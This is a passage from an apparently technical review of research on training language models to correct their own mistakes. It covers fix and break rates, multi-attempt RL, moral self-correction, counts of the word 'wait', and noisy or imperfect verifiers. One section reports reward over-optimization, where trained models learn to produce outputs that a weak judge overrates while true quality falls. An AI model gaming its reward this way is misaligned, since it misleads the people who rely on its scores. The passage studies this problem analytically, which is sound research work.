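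| RL | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% | 72% | 53% | 34% |

To separate sampling from deciding, Zhao and colleagues estimated three probabilities: that an attempt is right (p), that the model stops after a right answer (c), and that it tries again after a wrong one (w). A response ends correctly when the model stops on a right answer and incorrectly when it stops on a wrong one. Its final accuracy is therefore

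pc / (pc + (1 − p)(1 − w))

Suppose only 20% of attempts are right, the model always stops on a right answer, and it rejects half of its wrong ones. Its final accuracy is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. If it never rejects a wrong answer, accuracy stays at 20%.

These values are close to those measured for the RL model on the hardest problems. Its first-attempt accuracy fell from about 80% to below 20% as the numbers grew, but it still rejected 40% to 60% of its wrong answers. The fine-tuned model's rejection rate fell almost to zero. Both models nearly always stopped after a correct answer. The formula's predictions closely matched the RL model's measured accuracy.

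This is good evidence that RL preserved the model's tendency to reject wrong answers on unfamiliar problems. It is weaker evidence that these decisions explain most of the difference between the two models, because the RL model's first attempts also stayed more accurate. On the longest numbers, the fine-tuned model scored 0%, while the RL model scored 34%, with somewhat under 20% of its first attempts correct. Better first attempts could account for about half of that gap.

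The formula also assumes that every retry has the same chance of success as the first attempt. But the model is more likely to fail on a problem it has already failed, and a retry that follows a wrong solution may repeat its mistake. The assumption may hold better for multiplication, where many mistakes are isolated slips, than for problems the model has misunderstood. The estimates also rely on phrases such as "Let me recompute" to identify decisions to retry, and they leave out responses that reached the length limit.

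The theory behind the hypothesis is less convincing than the measurements. Its derivations leave out the limits on update size that real training programs use. The experiment's KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001, so it probably had little effect on the result. Equal token weighting can't by itself distinguish RL from imitation, since ordinary fine-tuning also weights tokens equally. A simpler explanation is that RL trains on the model's own responses and makes those that stop on a wrong answer less likely, whereas imitation never penalizes the model for stopping on a wrong answer. RL also used eight generated responses per problem in each of two passes, while fine-tuning made four passes over one example per problem, so the two methods didn't use equal training compute.

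### Training with more attempts

If training a model to revise once helps, training it to revise several times might help more. SCoRe trained on only two attempts. When Kumar and colleagues let the trained model make ten attempts at MATH problems, accuracy rose slightly after the second attempt and then leveled off. They suspect that later attempts quickly became unlike anything in the model's training.

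Jiang and colleagues tested this directly by training the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with up to two, three or four attempts and then letting each version make eight attempts. Compared with training on two attempts, training on three raised final accuracy by 0.3 points and training on four raised it by 1.0. When the trained models were used, extra attempts clearly brought diminishing returns, with most of the gain coming from the first revision. In training, adding a fourth attempt helped more than adding a third, but the differences are too small to establish a trend.

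Outside feedback can make further attempts more valuable. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained QwQ-32B to write fast programs for graphics processors. After each attempt, the model received feedback on whether its program ran correctly and how fast it was, then tried to improve the program. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scored zero.

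Kevin's training, unlike that of SCoRe and PAG, credited early attempts for later success. The reward for each attempt was its own score, plus 0.4 times the next score, 0.16 times the one after that, and so on. If a model writes an incorrect program, then a correct one at half the standard speed, then one at twice the standard speed, the scores are 0, 0.8 and 2.3. The incorrect program receives a reward of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 2.3, or about 0.69, from the two later scores. Crediting early attempts makes sense when a fast program usually takes several steps to develop. It would be riskier in mathematics, where it could reward a model for giving a wrong answer first.

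Baronio and colleagues compared training on four attempts with training on one. Each model wrote 128 programs for each of 100 new tasks, either as independent attempts or as 16 sequences of eight. The figures give the speed of the best correct program, averaged over tasks:

| Model | 128 independent attempts | 16 sequences of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Original QwQ-32B | 0.42× | 0.53× |
| Trained on one attempt | 0.70× | 0.85× |
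| Trained on four attempts | 0.65× | 1.10× |

Training on four attempts slightly reduced performance on independent attempts but tripled the gain from working in sequence, from 0.15 to 0.45. It improved the programs' speed more than their correctness, and with sequences of eight attempts, both trained models produced at least one correct program for 82% of tasks. Some of the advantage may come from extra training compute, because the four-attempt version generated 64 programs per task at each step and the one-attempt version generated 16. But the one-attempt version's reward had stopped rising by step 50, so more of the same training might not have closed the gap. Baronio and colleagues lacked the compute to try other numbers of attempts, so the Kevin results don't show whether returns diminish after the second or third attempt.

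*MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did vary the number of attempts. Its method uses further attempts only on problems the model can't yet solve. When all eight answers to a problem are wrong, another model, usually GPT-4o, explains what went wrong, and the model being trained uses that advice to write eight new answers. If only some are right, GRPO can compare them with the wrong ones. If all are right, a separate loss teaches the model to prefer them to the earlier wrong answers.

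After training with up to two rounds of advice, Qwen3-4B averaged 68.4% on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, compared with 61.2% after ordinary GRPO. When an untrained copy of Qwen3-4B gave the advice instead of GPT-4o, the average was 65.6%, so most of the gain didn't depend on a stronger teacher. As Li and colleagues allowed more rounds during training, accuracy rose quickly at first and then leveled off, while the time per training step kept increasing. This is the clearest case of diminishing returns from more training attempts. The main tests allowed one response per problem and gave no advice, so the results aren't evidence of better self-correction.

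## What changes as training runs longer

Most of the results above compare a model before and after training. Seeing how self-correction changes during training requires measuring the same model at several points in one run, which few studies do. Kumar and colleagues did this for fine-tuning and found that longer training improved their model's corrections of a fixed set of old answers but worsened its corrections of its own new answers. The other available data mostly cover behaviors that are easier to count than corrections, such as how closely a model follows a request to avoid bias or how often it writes "wait."

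### Asking a model to avoid bias

In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) varied both training length and model size. They tested eight sizes of Anthropic's language models, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, after 50 and 100 steps of training and then every 100 steps up to 1,000. The training used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with a reward model, to make the models helpful in conversation.

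Each model answered test questions under three prompts: the question alone, the question with a request to avoid bias, and the question with that request plus an instruction to write about how to avoid bias before answering. The request came with the question, so the models never revised a first answer, and fix and break rates don't apply. The paper uses "moral self-correction" to mean the difference between a model's default behavior and its behavior when asked to avoid bias. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this difference to the models' ability to follow instructions and to understand what people mean by stereotyping and discrimination.

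Longer training affected the three tests differently. One question in BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype. After 800 steps, the request alone reduced the largest model's bias score by about 43%, and the request with written reasoning reduced it by about 84%. More training lowered that model's score under all three prompts, including the bare question, but most under the simple request, so both its default answers and its response to the instruction improved.

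Winogender asks a model to fill in a pronoun for a person in a given occupation, such as nursing. It measures the correlation between how readily the model uses female pronouns for an occupation and the share of its workers who are women. After only 50 training steps, the request with written reasoning brought the largest model's correlation from about 0.6 to about zero, mainly because the model switched to neutral pronouns. Further training had no clear effect at any model size.

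In the third test, a law professor asks whether to admit a student to a class, and the experimenters change only the student's race. After 50 steps, the largest model was 15 percentage points less likely to recommend a Black student than an identical white one, even when asked to ignore race. The gap closed at about 600 steps. By 1,000 steps, the model was 10 points more likely to recommend the Black student. When the model wrote out its reasoning, the gap closed at about 200 steps and then also reversed.

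Ganguli and colleagues take no position on whether favoring Black students is desirable, which they say depends on context and local law. But they prompted the model for recommendations "in no way based on the race or gender of the student," and it followed that instruction best partway through training. A steady trend over training steps therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model is improving.

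The paper concludes that moral self-correction appears at 22 billion parameters. BBQ and the admissions test are weak evidence for this, because the smaller models showed almost no bias by default on either and so had little to correct. Winogender is more informative, since the default correlation was about 0.6 at every size and the request lowered it only in models with at least 22 billion parameters. But Winogender is also the test where longer training made no difference.

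Later work found the ability in smaller models. Liu, Xue and colleagues (*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, 2024) tested seven models from 355 million to 70 billion parameters and found that all those with at least 3.8 billion gave fairer answers when asked to. The 3.8-billion model, Microsoft's Phi-3, did better on BBQ than Llama 2 models up to 18 times its size. The researchers credit Phi-3's safety training, but the two families also differ in data and design, and the experiment did not compare checkpoints. When the prompt instead asked for a biased answer, the 7-billion and 70-billion Llama 2 models became more biased on every task, which suggests that much of the ability is just following the prompt.

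Liu, Mao and colleagues (2024) did have a model revise its text. In *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality*, they repeatedly asked Mistral 7B to make its responses less toxic. The toxicity score fell over several rounds, but the model often kept the offensive phrase and added harmless text after it. One response reported that the goalkeeper Hope Solo had called Sweden's team "a bunch of cowards." The next version kept those words and added that many people had found the statement insensitive. Responses followed a similar pattern for 87% of 300 sampled prompts. The paper calls the correction superficial because the automatic score for a whole passage can fall even when the offensive phrase remains.

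The same group's later paper, *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025), reports that improvement levels off after about six rounds of detoxification and after one round on multiple-choice questions. The extra rounds add inference compute while the weights stay fixed. Neither paper tests whether longer training makes the corrections less superficial.

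### Counting reflective words

The best-known evidence that RL teaches reflection comes from DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from a pretrained model, with no fine-tuning on worked examples. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps.

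Three experts drew up a list of ten reflective words, including "wait," "mistake," "verify," "but" and "however." The model's use of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training, but "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. In one response from the middle of training, the model wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

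Longer responses could explain much of the overall rise, because the reported figure is a count and responses grew throughout training. If a model always wrote one reflective word in every 200, responses six times as long would contain six times as many reflective words. Words such as "but" and "however" also have many uses unrelated to checking.

The late surge in "wait" may reflect a higher limit on response length as much as the accumulated training. It came at around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The paper attributes a jump in both accuracy and response length to this change. The word counts also don't show whether the model corrected anything after writing "wait."

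### Where "wait" comes from

A model that writes "wait" after RL may have learned to do so earlier. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through 120 models and checkpoints, counting its uses per 1,000 tokens to control for response length. Their clearest case is OLMo-3, whose developers released checkpoints from every stage of training. Before any RL, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate rose from 0.04 after its main pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage whose data included written reasoning from other models, and to 4.94 in the finished base model.

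RL alone rarely led models to start writing "wait." Kou and colleagues examined 18 RL runs that started from base models that didn't use the word. Median accuracy gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, were 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the models still almost never wrote "wait." Other phrases, such as "hold on" and "let me check," did not take its place. By contrast, 13 of 14 models began to write "wait" after fine-tuning on reasoning that contained it.

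When a model already used the word, the effect of RL depended on the training recipe:

| Starting model and training | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Open-Reasoner-Zero RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| OLMo-3 7B base, released RL recipe | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.1 → 12.7 |
| MiMo-7B base, released RL recipe | 65.8% → 76.4% | 5.0 → 6.6 |
| OLMo-3 7B, RL after fine-tuning | 90.0% → 91.0% | 3.9 → 4.5 |
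| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write "wait," then RL | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.5 → 0 |

The last row is the most direct evidence against treating "Wait" as a sign of progress. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned the small Qwen model on 512 solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait," then trained it for 400 steps with GRPO. The word disappeared while accuracy nearly doubled. Responses also became much shorter, but a second experiment with a higher length limit gave almost the same result.

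Two recipes moved the rate in opposite directions from the same starting model. After 400 steps from the OLMo-3 base, the released recipe had raised the rate to 1.58 times its starting value, while GRPO without a KL penalty had lowered it to 0.81 times. In the released run, the rate peaked at 17.0 around step 1,900 and then fell.

These results don't settle what happened in R1-Zero. The 18 runs started from Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 models with at most 32 billion parameters, while R1-Zero has about 670 billion. In one exception, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters almost never wrote "wait" before RL but wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens afterward, mostly to open a correction. Kou and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data contained reasoning text, which could also be true of DeepSeek's base model.

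They also tested whether the word signals a mistake. They gave each OLMo-3 checkpoint a partial solution, either correct or with one injected arithmetic error, and checked whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. Over the released RL run, it became more common after errors, rising from 47.1% to 73.7% of cases. After correct steps it rose from 19.9% to 25.4%. A standard measure of sensitivity combines the two rates:

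d′ = z(rate after errors) − z(rate after correct steps)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve, and a d′ of zero means the word carries no information about errors. This model's d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29, so it did become better at reacting to mistakes.

Most uses of "wait" could still be false alarms. If one step in 20 were wrong, the trained model would write "wait" after an incorrect step in 3.7% of all steps and after a correct one in 24.1%. Only about 13% of its uses would follow a mistake, compared with 11% for the base model. The test also stops before the repair, so it doesn't show whether the model fixes the errors it reacts to.

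This improvement did not occur in every run. When RL followed fine-tuning, d′ for reflective words as a group rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model but fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in the 32-billion-parameter model.

Replacing word counts with another language model's judgments of reflection is risky. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from the OLMo-3 base model and the last RL checkpoint, without knowing which model had written them. By the panel's labels, weighted to represent all the sentences, the share that revised earlier work rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By one AI judge's labels of the same sentences, the share fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second AI judge's labels roughly matched the panel's.

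### Checking whether the answer changes

A more direct measure compares successive answers within one response. Kang and colleagues, whose fine-tuning experiment found that reflective examples mainly improved first answers, also analyzed eight finished reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. They collected 3,427 responses from each model on five sets of mathematics problems. They marked the candidate answers as in the fine-tuning experiment and counted the text between two successive candidates as one reflection. People who checked 426 of the marks judged 94% correct.

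Over 90% of the reflections ended with the same answer as before or with another correct one. In most models, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. The text after the first candidate answer made up between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. Stopping the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared cut token use by 24.5% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.9%.

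The 2% figure is not a fix rate, because its denominator includes every reflection on an answer that was already right. Since breaks can only reduce the gain, the fix rate must be at least

ρ ≥ Δ / (1 − a)

If a model gets 90% of its first candidates right and reflection raises its accuracy by 3.5 points, it must have fixed at least 35% of its wrong first candidates, even if nearly all its reflections only confirmed an answer. At 50% first-candidate accuracy, the same gain requires fixing only 7%. The small gains therefore show that reflection added little to final accuracy, but they don't show that the models were equally poor at fixing wrong candidates.

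As in the fine-tuning experiment, the analysis counts any correction made before the first candidate answer toward first-answer accuracy. RL could therefore make corrections during the working more common while the gain after the first candidate stays the same. Kou and colleagues' injected-error test can detect a model's reaction to a mistake in the working, but it doesn't follow the solution to a final answer.

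These were also finished models, some trained by RL and others on text from a stronger model. A 2-point gain at the end of training could have grown from 0 or shrunk from 5 as first answers improved. Repeating the analysis on checkpoints from one run would show which happened.

### Counting repairs in an image model

The most complete record of repairs during a training run comes from Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026). In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, they trained BAGEL, an open model that interprets and generates images. The model draws an image from a written request, inspects the result, writes down what is wrong and edits the image, up to three times. During use, it receives no outside information about whether an image is right, so this is intrinsic self-correction.

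Fan and colleagues first fine-tuned BAGEL on 29,529 examples of inspection and editing produced by other models, then applied RL for 1,000 updates. For each request, the model drew one initial image and made 16 separate attempts to improve it. An automatic checker scored every image. The reward combined the final score with bonuses for helpful edits and penalties for harmful edits or for stopping while the image was still wrong. All 16 attempts started from the same image, so a lucky first image could not make one attempt look better than another.

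The initial drawing received no RL signal, so first-attempt accuracy hardly changed. This removes the main difficulty in interpreting Δ. The results below are for the 553 requests in GenEval, a test of whether an image contains the right objects, colors, numbers and positions:

| Model | Right at first | Right after editing | Fix rate (ρ) | Break rate (δ) | Edits per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
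| Original BAGEL, made to edit | 71% | 77% | 27.6% | 3.6% | 3 |
| After fine-tuning | 70% | 72% | 20.6% | 6.5% | 1.65 |
| After fine-tuning, made to edit | 70% | 72% | 28.8% | 9.7% | 3 |
| After 100 RL updates | 71% | 75% | 35.6% | 9.5% | 3 |
| After 500 RL updates | 71% | 82% | 61.1% | 9.3% | 3 |
| After 1,000 RL updates | 73% | 84% | 64.9% | 8.8% | 3 |

The fix rate more than tripled between the end of fine-tuning and the end of RL, partly because the model made more edits. The fine-tuned model usually stopped early, and when Fan and colleagues made it edit three times, it fixed 28.8% of its wrong images instead of 20.6%. RL still more than doubled the fix rate from that fairer baseline.

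Most of the improvement came in the first half of the run. After 500 updates, the fix rate was about 32 points higher than that of the fine-tuned model that made three edits. It rose only 3.8 points over the next 500 updates. That later rise could be due to chance, because it is smaller than its standard error of about 5.5 points, given roughly 150 wrong images at each checkpoint.

The model broke a smaller share of correct images as training went on, but this improvement did not carry over to the GenEval test. During training, the share of edits that repaired an image rose from 11% to 38%, and the share of initially correct images that the model broke fell from 20% to 10%. On GenEval, this break rate rose from 6.5% to 8.8%. The number of edits explains the rise. The fine-tuned model broke 9.7% of its correct images when it also made three edits, so the break rate barely changed when the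 number of edits was equal. The training images came from a faster and more random drawing process, which may have left more room for improvement.

The trained model also made all three edits on GenEval, so it didn't learn to leave a correct image alone. The original BAGEL broke only 3.6% of its correct images when forced to edit three times. Fine-tuning raised this rate, and RL did not bring it back down to 3.6%. The model still improved overall because it fixed many more incorrect images.

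Fan and colleagues also compared revision with fresh attempts. A version of BAGEL trained with ordinary RL on single images was better at first drawings, so they let it draw four images and choose the best. It scored 80%, while the model that drew one image and edited it three times scored 84%. On 62 requests where four separate images from the original model all failed, the model trained to revise succeeded 60% of the time and the fine-tuned one 12%. So the gain from revision did not come only from extra tries.

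RL mostly made the model use an ability it already had. Before RL, a single attempt by the fine-tuned model usually failed to repair an image, but at least one of 16 attempts succeeded for 78% of the failing training images. Fan and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from the model's internal activity whether an image was right. These worked about equally well before and after RL, so the model's internal information about errors had hardly changed, even though its edits corrected them much more often.

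One of their variants shows why a larger Δ is not necessarily better. Without the bonus for spreading improvement over several edits, Δ was 16 points instead of 11, but the accuracy of initial images had fallen to 63%, so the final score was 79% instead of 84%. The initial images got worse even though RL never trained them directly, presumably because drawing and editing share weights.

It is uncertain how far these curves apply to text, because an error in a proof may be harder to see than a missing dog or a wrongly colored tie. The checker used in training followed the same scoring rules as GenEval, but the trained model also scored 3.5 to 11 points higher than the fine-tuned model on three other image tests, so it had learned more than how to satisfy that checker.

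### Stopping less often after a wrong solution

Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, tracked how a text model responded to a fixed set of errors. They trained Qwen3-8B by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities for each next token. Here the student and teacher were copies of the same model. The student saw only the problem and wrote a solution, while the teacher also saw a correct solution.

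Earlier versions of the method kept the teacher's weights fixed. Yin and colleagues found that a fixed teacher gave poor guidance on mistakes. Even with the correct solution in its prompt, the teacher assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping at the end of a wrong solution. So they replaced the teacher with a copy of the current student after every update. They also trained the student on shorter rewrites of its own responses, using only rewrites that reached the right answer.

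The researchers gave each checkpoint the same wrong solutions to competition problems. The probability of stopping at the end of a solution fell from 92.6% to 26.3% over 200 training steps. At points where the stored solution continued with a reconsideration, the probability of its opening word, such as "Wait," rose from 30.1% to 77.0%. Most of that rise came within the first 50 to 100 steps. Because the errors were the same for every checkpoint, differences in their difficulty can't explain the trend.

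These probabilities don't measure how often the model corrects its mistakes, because a model can continue after a wrong answer and reach the same answer again. Yin and colleagues also measured them only on wrong solutions, so the curve would fall in the same way if the model had become less likely to stop after any solution, right or wrong. A fair test would include right solutions too and count how many final answers are right.

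Accuracy did rise sharply, but so did the amount of text. The results below average four sets of competition problems. Qwen3 has a reasoning mode that users can turn on or off, and the training and the main tests kept it off:

| Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, reasoning off | 19.5% | 3,922 |
| Fixed teacher (earlier method) | 30.4% | 6,009 |
| Fixed teacher, made to continue | 30.8% | 16,384 |
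| Updated teacher and short rewrites | 66.0% | 17,561 |
| The same, cut off at about 8,000 tokens | 28.5% | 7,565 |
| Untrained, reasoning on | 62.1% | 18,120 |

Most of the gain depends on using more inference compute as well as on the training. When Yin and colleagues cut the new model's responses off at about 8,000 tokens, it did no better than the earlier method. But making the earlier model continue to 16,384 tokens added only 0.4 points, so length alone does not explain the result.

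In the last row, the untrained model scored 62.1% with its reasoning mode on, only 3.9 points below the trained model and with about the same number of tokens. Much of the training may have taught the model to do with the mode off what it could already do with the mode on. This explanation fits another model, Gemma-4-12B, less well, because its accuracy rose from 56.2% to 63.6% while its responses stayed almost exactly the same length. The published figures do not show whether better first attempts or more repairs caused the rise.

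Longer training did not always improve accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on the short rewrites peaked at step 100 of 200. The 4-billion-parameter model trained without the rewrites peaked at step 50 and then declined, while the version trained on them stayed near 61% through step 200.

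## Better rewards and better verifiers

More training strengthens whatever the reward favors, so the value of that training depends on how good the reward is. A reward or verifier can be wrong too often, or it can start out accurate and become less so as the model learns which outputs are overrated. Even a correct verdict may be of little use for revision if it doesn't locate the error.

### How often the reward is right

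Automatic checks make mistakes even in mathematics. A program that compares text would reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the answer key gives (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. The key itself can also be wrong. Two papers tested how much such errors matter in RL. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) found little loss from moderate noise, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) found losses at every noise level it tested.

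| | Plesner and colleagues | Zhu and Kang |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | Inverted grades, drawn anew each time a problem comes up | Wrong answer keys that stay wrong throughout training |
| Noise level | 5% to 50% | 10% to 100% |
| Task | Short Python programs | Mathematics, then database queries |
| Models | Mainly Qwen3-8B and GLM4 9B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters |
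| Measure | Average share of program tests passed | Share of problems solved |
| Change from clean rewards | −0.6 points at 20%, −2.0 at 30%, −8.4 at 40% | −1.5 points at 10%, −9.8 at 100% |

The main difference is whether the errors average out. In Plesner and colleagues' main experiment, an error inverts the grades of all the answers to a problem at once. Take again the case where 4 of 16 answers are right, so GRPO gives right answers an advantage of +0.75 and wrong ones −0.25. With inverted grades, the 12 wrong answers score 1, the average becomes 0.75, and the advantages are −0.75 for right answers and +0.25 for wrong ones. The update goes exactly backward. But if this happens with probability p, independently each time, the average advantage is

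(1 − 2p) · A

where A is the advantage with correct grades. At 20% noise the model still gets 60% of the correct signal on average, and at 50% it gets none. (Limits on the size of each update make this approximate.)

A wrong answer key trains the model toward the same wrong answer every time the problem comes up. Zhu and Kang also took their wrong keys from the untrained model's mistakes, which it could easily repeat. With these keys, the model's average reward during training was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys.

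The same noise level therefore means different things in the two papers. Inverting half of the grades at random removes all information about which answers are right, and Qwen3-8B's late score fell from 0.890 to 0.355. If half of the answer keys are wrong, the model can still learn from the correct half, and accuracy ended only a few points below that of clean training. The results are compatible at 10% noise, where Plesner and colleagues measured a loss of 0.6 points. Zhu and Kang's loss of 1.5 points falls within the 95% interval of that measurement, which runs from a loss of 3.0 to a gain of 1.8.

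The papers don't conflict, but both titles are too strong. Inverting whole groups was among the mildest kinds of noise that Plesner and colleagues tested. When 10% errors affected individual answers or program tests, Qwen3-8B's best score fell from 0.900 to between 0.854 and 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups. Individual errors can change which answers in a group look best. Plesner and colleagues tested each kind of individual error in only two runs, and they do not claim that any particular noise level is safe in general.

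According to Zhu and Kang, mislabeled data also explains an earlier result that made correct answer keys seem unimportant. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL with entirely wrong keys came within 5% of the accuracy from correct ones on MATH-500, but at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right, some because the problem had several valid answers. After Zhu and Kang removed these correct keys, training on the remaining wrong ones scored 9.0 points below training on correct ones, no better than rewarding the answer's format alone. At 50% noise, five modified RL algorithms, including one that used the true noise rate, did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO.

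Ordinary human mistakes in the training data had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and corrected 372 of them. The five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher after training on the corrected examples than on the originals.

Both papers graded single answers, so neither shows how reward errors affect the fix rate ρ or the break rate δ. Wrong answer keys could be especially harmful in training over two attempts. A model that answers correctly and then switches to the key's wrong answer would be rewarded as if it had corrected itself, and a bonus for improvement such as SCoRe's would increase that mistaken reward. An experimenter could measure this effect by training copies of one model over two attempts, changing only the accuracy of the reward, and reporting a, ρ and δ for each copy.

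### Rewards that a model learns to exploit

A reward that is accurate at the start of training may not stay accurate. Plesner and colleagues replaced program tests with a judge, a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached 0.871 on the real tests, compared with 0.900 when trained on the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

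Both judges approved over 90% of real passes, but the smaller one also approved more failures. That could plausibly explain the decline, since a model can learn to produce the failures that a judge approves. But each judge had only one training run, and the two differ in more than accuracy.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) described how, as a policy trains against a reward model, its score from that model keeps rising after its true quality has begun to fall. The paper predates most RL with automatic checks, but the problem remains wherever a model does the grading.

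Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, found the same divergence in creative writing. They trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, using a judge that scored each story against a fixed list of criteria. The training reward rose nearly to its maximum, but comparisons with the untrained model's stories showed no consistent improvement.

Their alternative changes the judging criteria during training. A frozen copy of the original model compares stories in pairs, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Every 100 steps, the training program adds a new criterion, which gets half of the total weight while the earlier ones share the rest. The model's win rate against its untrained version was still rising after 1,000 steps and reached about 75% by step 1,300. With fixed criteria, it leveled off at 55% to 65%. The two setups differ in both the form of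 the judgments and the criteria, so the results don't separate their effects. They do show that training had stalled because of the reward, not because the model had reached its limit.

### Checking the steps as well as the answer

Even with a correct answer key, training can reward bad reasoning, because a solution may contain mistakes that cancel out. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (Zhang, 2026) tested whether filtering out such solutions matters over several rounds of training. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning on the model's own solutions, as in STaR, rather than RL.

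In each of five rounds, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote eight solutions to each of 7,473 GSM8K training problems, and the next round's model learned from the solutions that passed a filter. The strictest filter required a correct final answer and checked the reasoning in three ways. It recalculated the arithmetic and required at least 80% of the calculations it could read to be correct. It also looked for quantities that changed without explanation and for impossible values, such as a negative number of people.

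| Filter | Solutions kept in round 1 | GSM8K, round 1 | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH-500, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random solution per problem) | 7,473 | 82.1% | 73.2% | 41.4% |
| Right answer | 46,836 | 84.8% | 85.8% | 46.2% |
| Most common answer | 47,561 | 84.0% | 85.1% | 48.0% |
| Right answer and step checks | 30,983 | 84.2% | 91.0% | 51.2% |

The model started at 80.5% on GSM8K and 45.5% on MATH-500. After one round, accuracy was slightly higher with the answer check than with the step checks. Accuracy with the answer check then peaked at 86.6% in round 3, while accuracy with the step checks rose in every round, so the first-round results favored the weaker filter.

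The final 5.2-point difference on GSM8K is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to come from the sampling of test problems. Its cause is less clear. A third of the solutions with right answers failed the step checks. Zhang describes these as lucky guesses, but the checks look for patterns in the text and probably reject some sound solutions too. Responses were also limited to 2,048 tokens, which is short for a reasoning model. If the step checks favored solutions that finished within that limit, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to write such solutions.

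The unfiltered model's decline is also hard to attribute to data quality alone, because that model trained on one solution per problem, while the answer check kept more than six. All of these scores are for single answers, so they don't show whether cleaner reasoning makes a model better at correcting its mistakes.

### Feedback that says where the error is

Training on answer keys can teach a verifier to recognize a wrong solution, but answer keys contain no examples of useful criticism. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) get such examples from the model itself. A model that can't find the flaw in a solution on its own may find it by comparing the solution with a correct one.

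The system has a generator and a verifier, both starting as Qwen3-8B in the main experiments. The generator writes a solution, and the verifier accepts it or rejects it with written comments. After a rejection, the generator revises its solution, and the process repeats for up to 20 rounds.

They train the verifier by distillation, with the same model as teacher and student, as in Yin and colleagues' experiment. Both see the problem and the generator's attempt, but only the teacher also sees a reference solution. The student writes a verdict and comments, and training reduces

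D( V(z | x, y) ‖ V(z | x, y, y*) )

where x is the problem, y the attempt, y* the reference solution and z the verdict with its comments. V gives the verifier's probabilities, and D measures how far apart the two distributions are. A second term in the training objective rewards correct verdicts. The trained verifier then works without reference solutions.

Yin and colleagues' fixed teacher gave poor guidance on mistakes even with the correct solution in its prompt. The teacher here has an easier task because it is explicitly prompted to judge the attempt.

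Wu and Raghunathan tested the system on about 300 competition-style problems. Half were "hard" problems, which Qwen3-8B solved in under 20% of 32 attempts, and half were "hardest" problems, which it never solved. With the original generator, accuracy on the hard problems after 20 rounds was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. On the hardest problems, the trained verifier roughly doubled accuracy, but only to 5.5%. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped slightly, and ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's comments didn't help.

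In another experiment, Wu and Raghunathan isolated the effect of the verifier's comments by replacing its verdicts on the generator's answers with the true ones. On the hard problems, comments from the untrained verifier added 5.2 points compared with a bare message that the solution appeared to be wrong, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2. Information about the error therefore helps the generator more than a message saying only that there is one.

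The trained verifier also resisted a form of over-optimization that occurs without any change to the weights. With the untrained verifier, the generator's solutions scored higher from round to round but were no more likely to be correct. When both verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those accepted by the trained verifier were about three to five times as likely to be correct.

### Training the generator with the verifier

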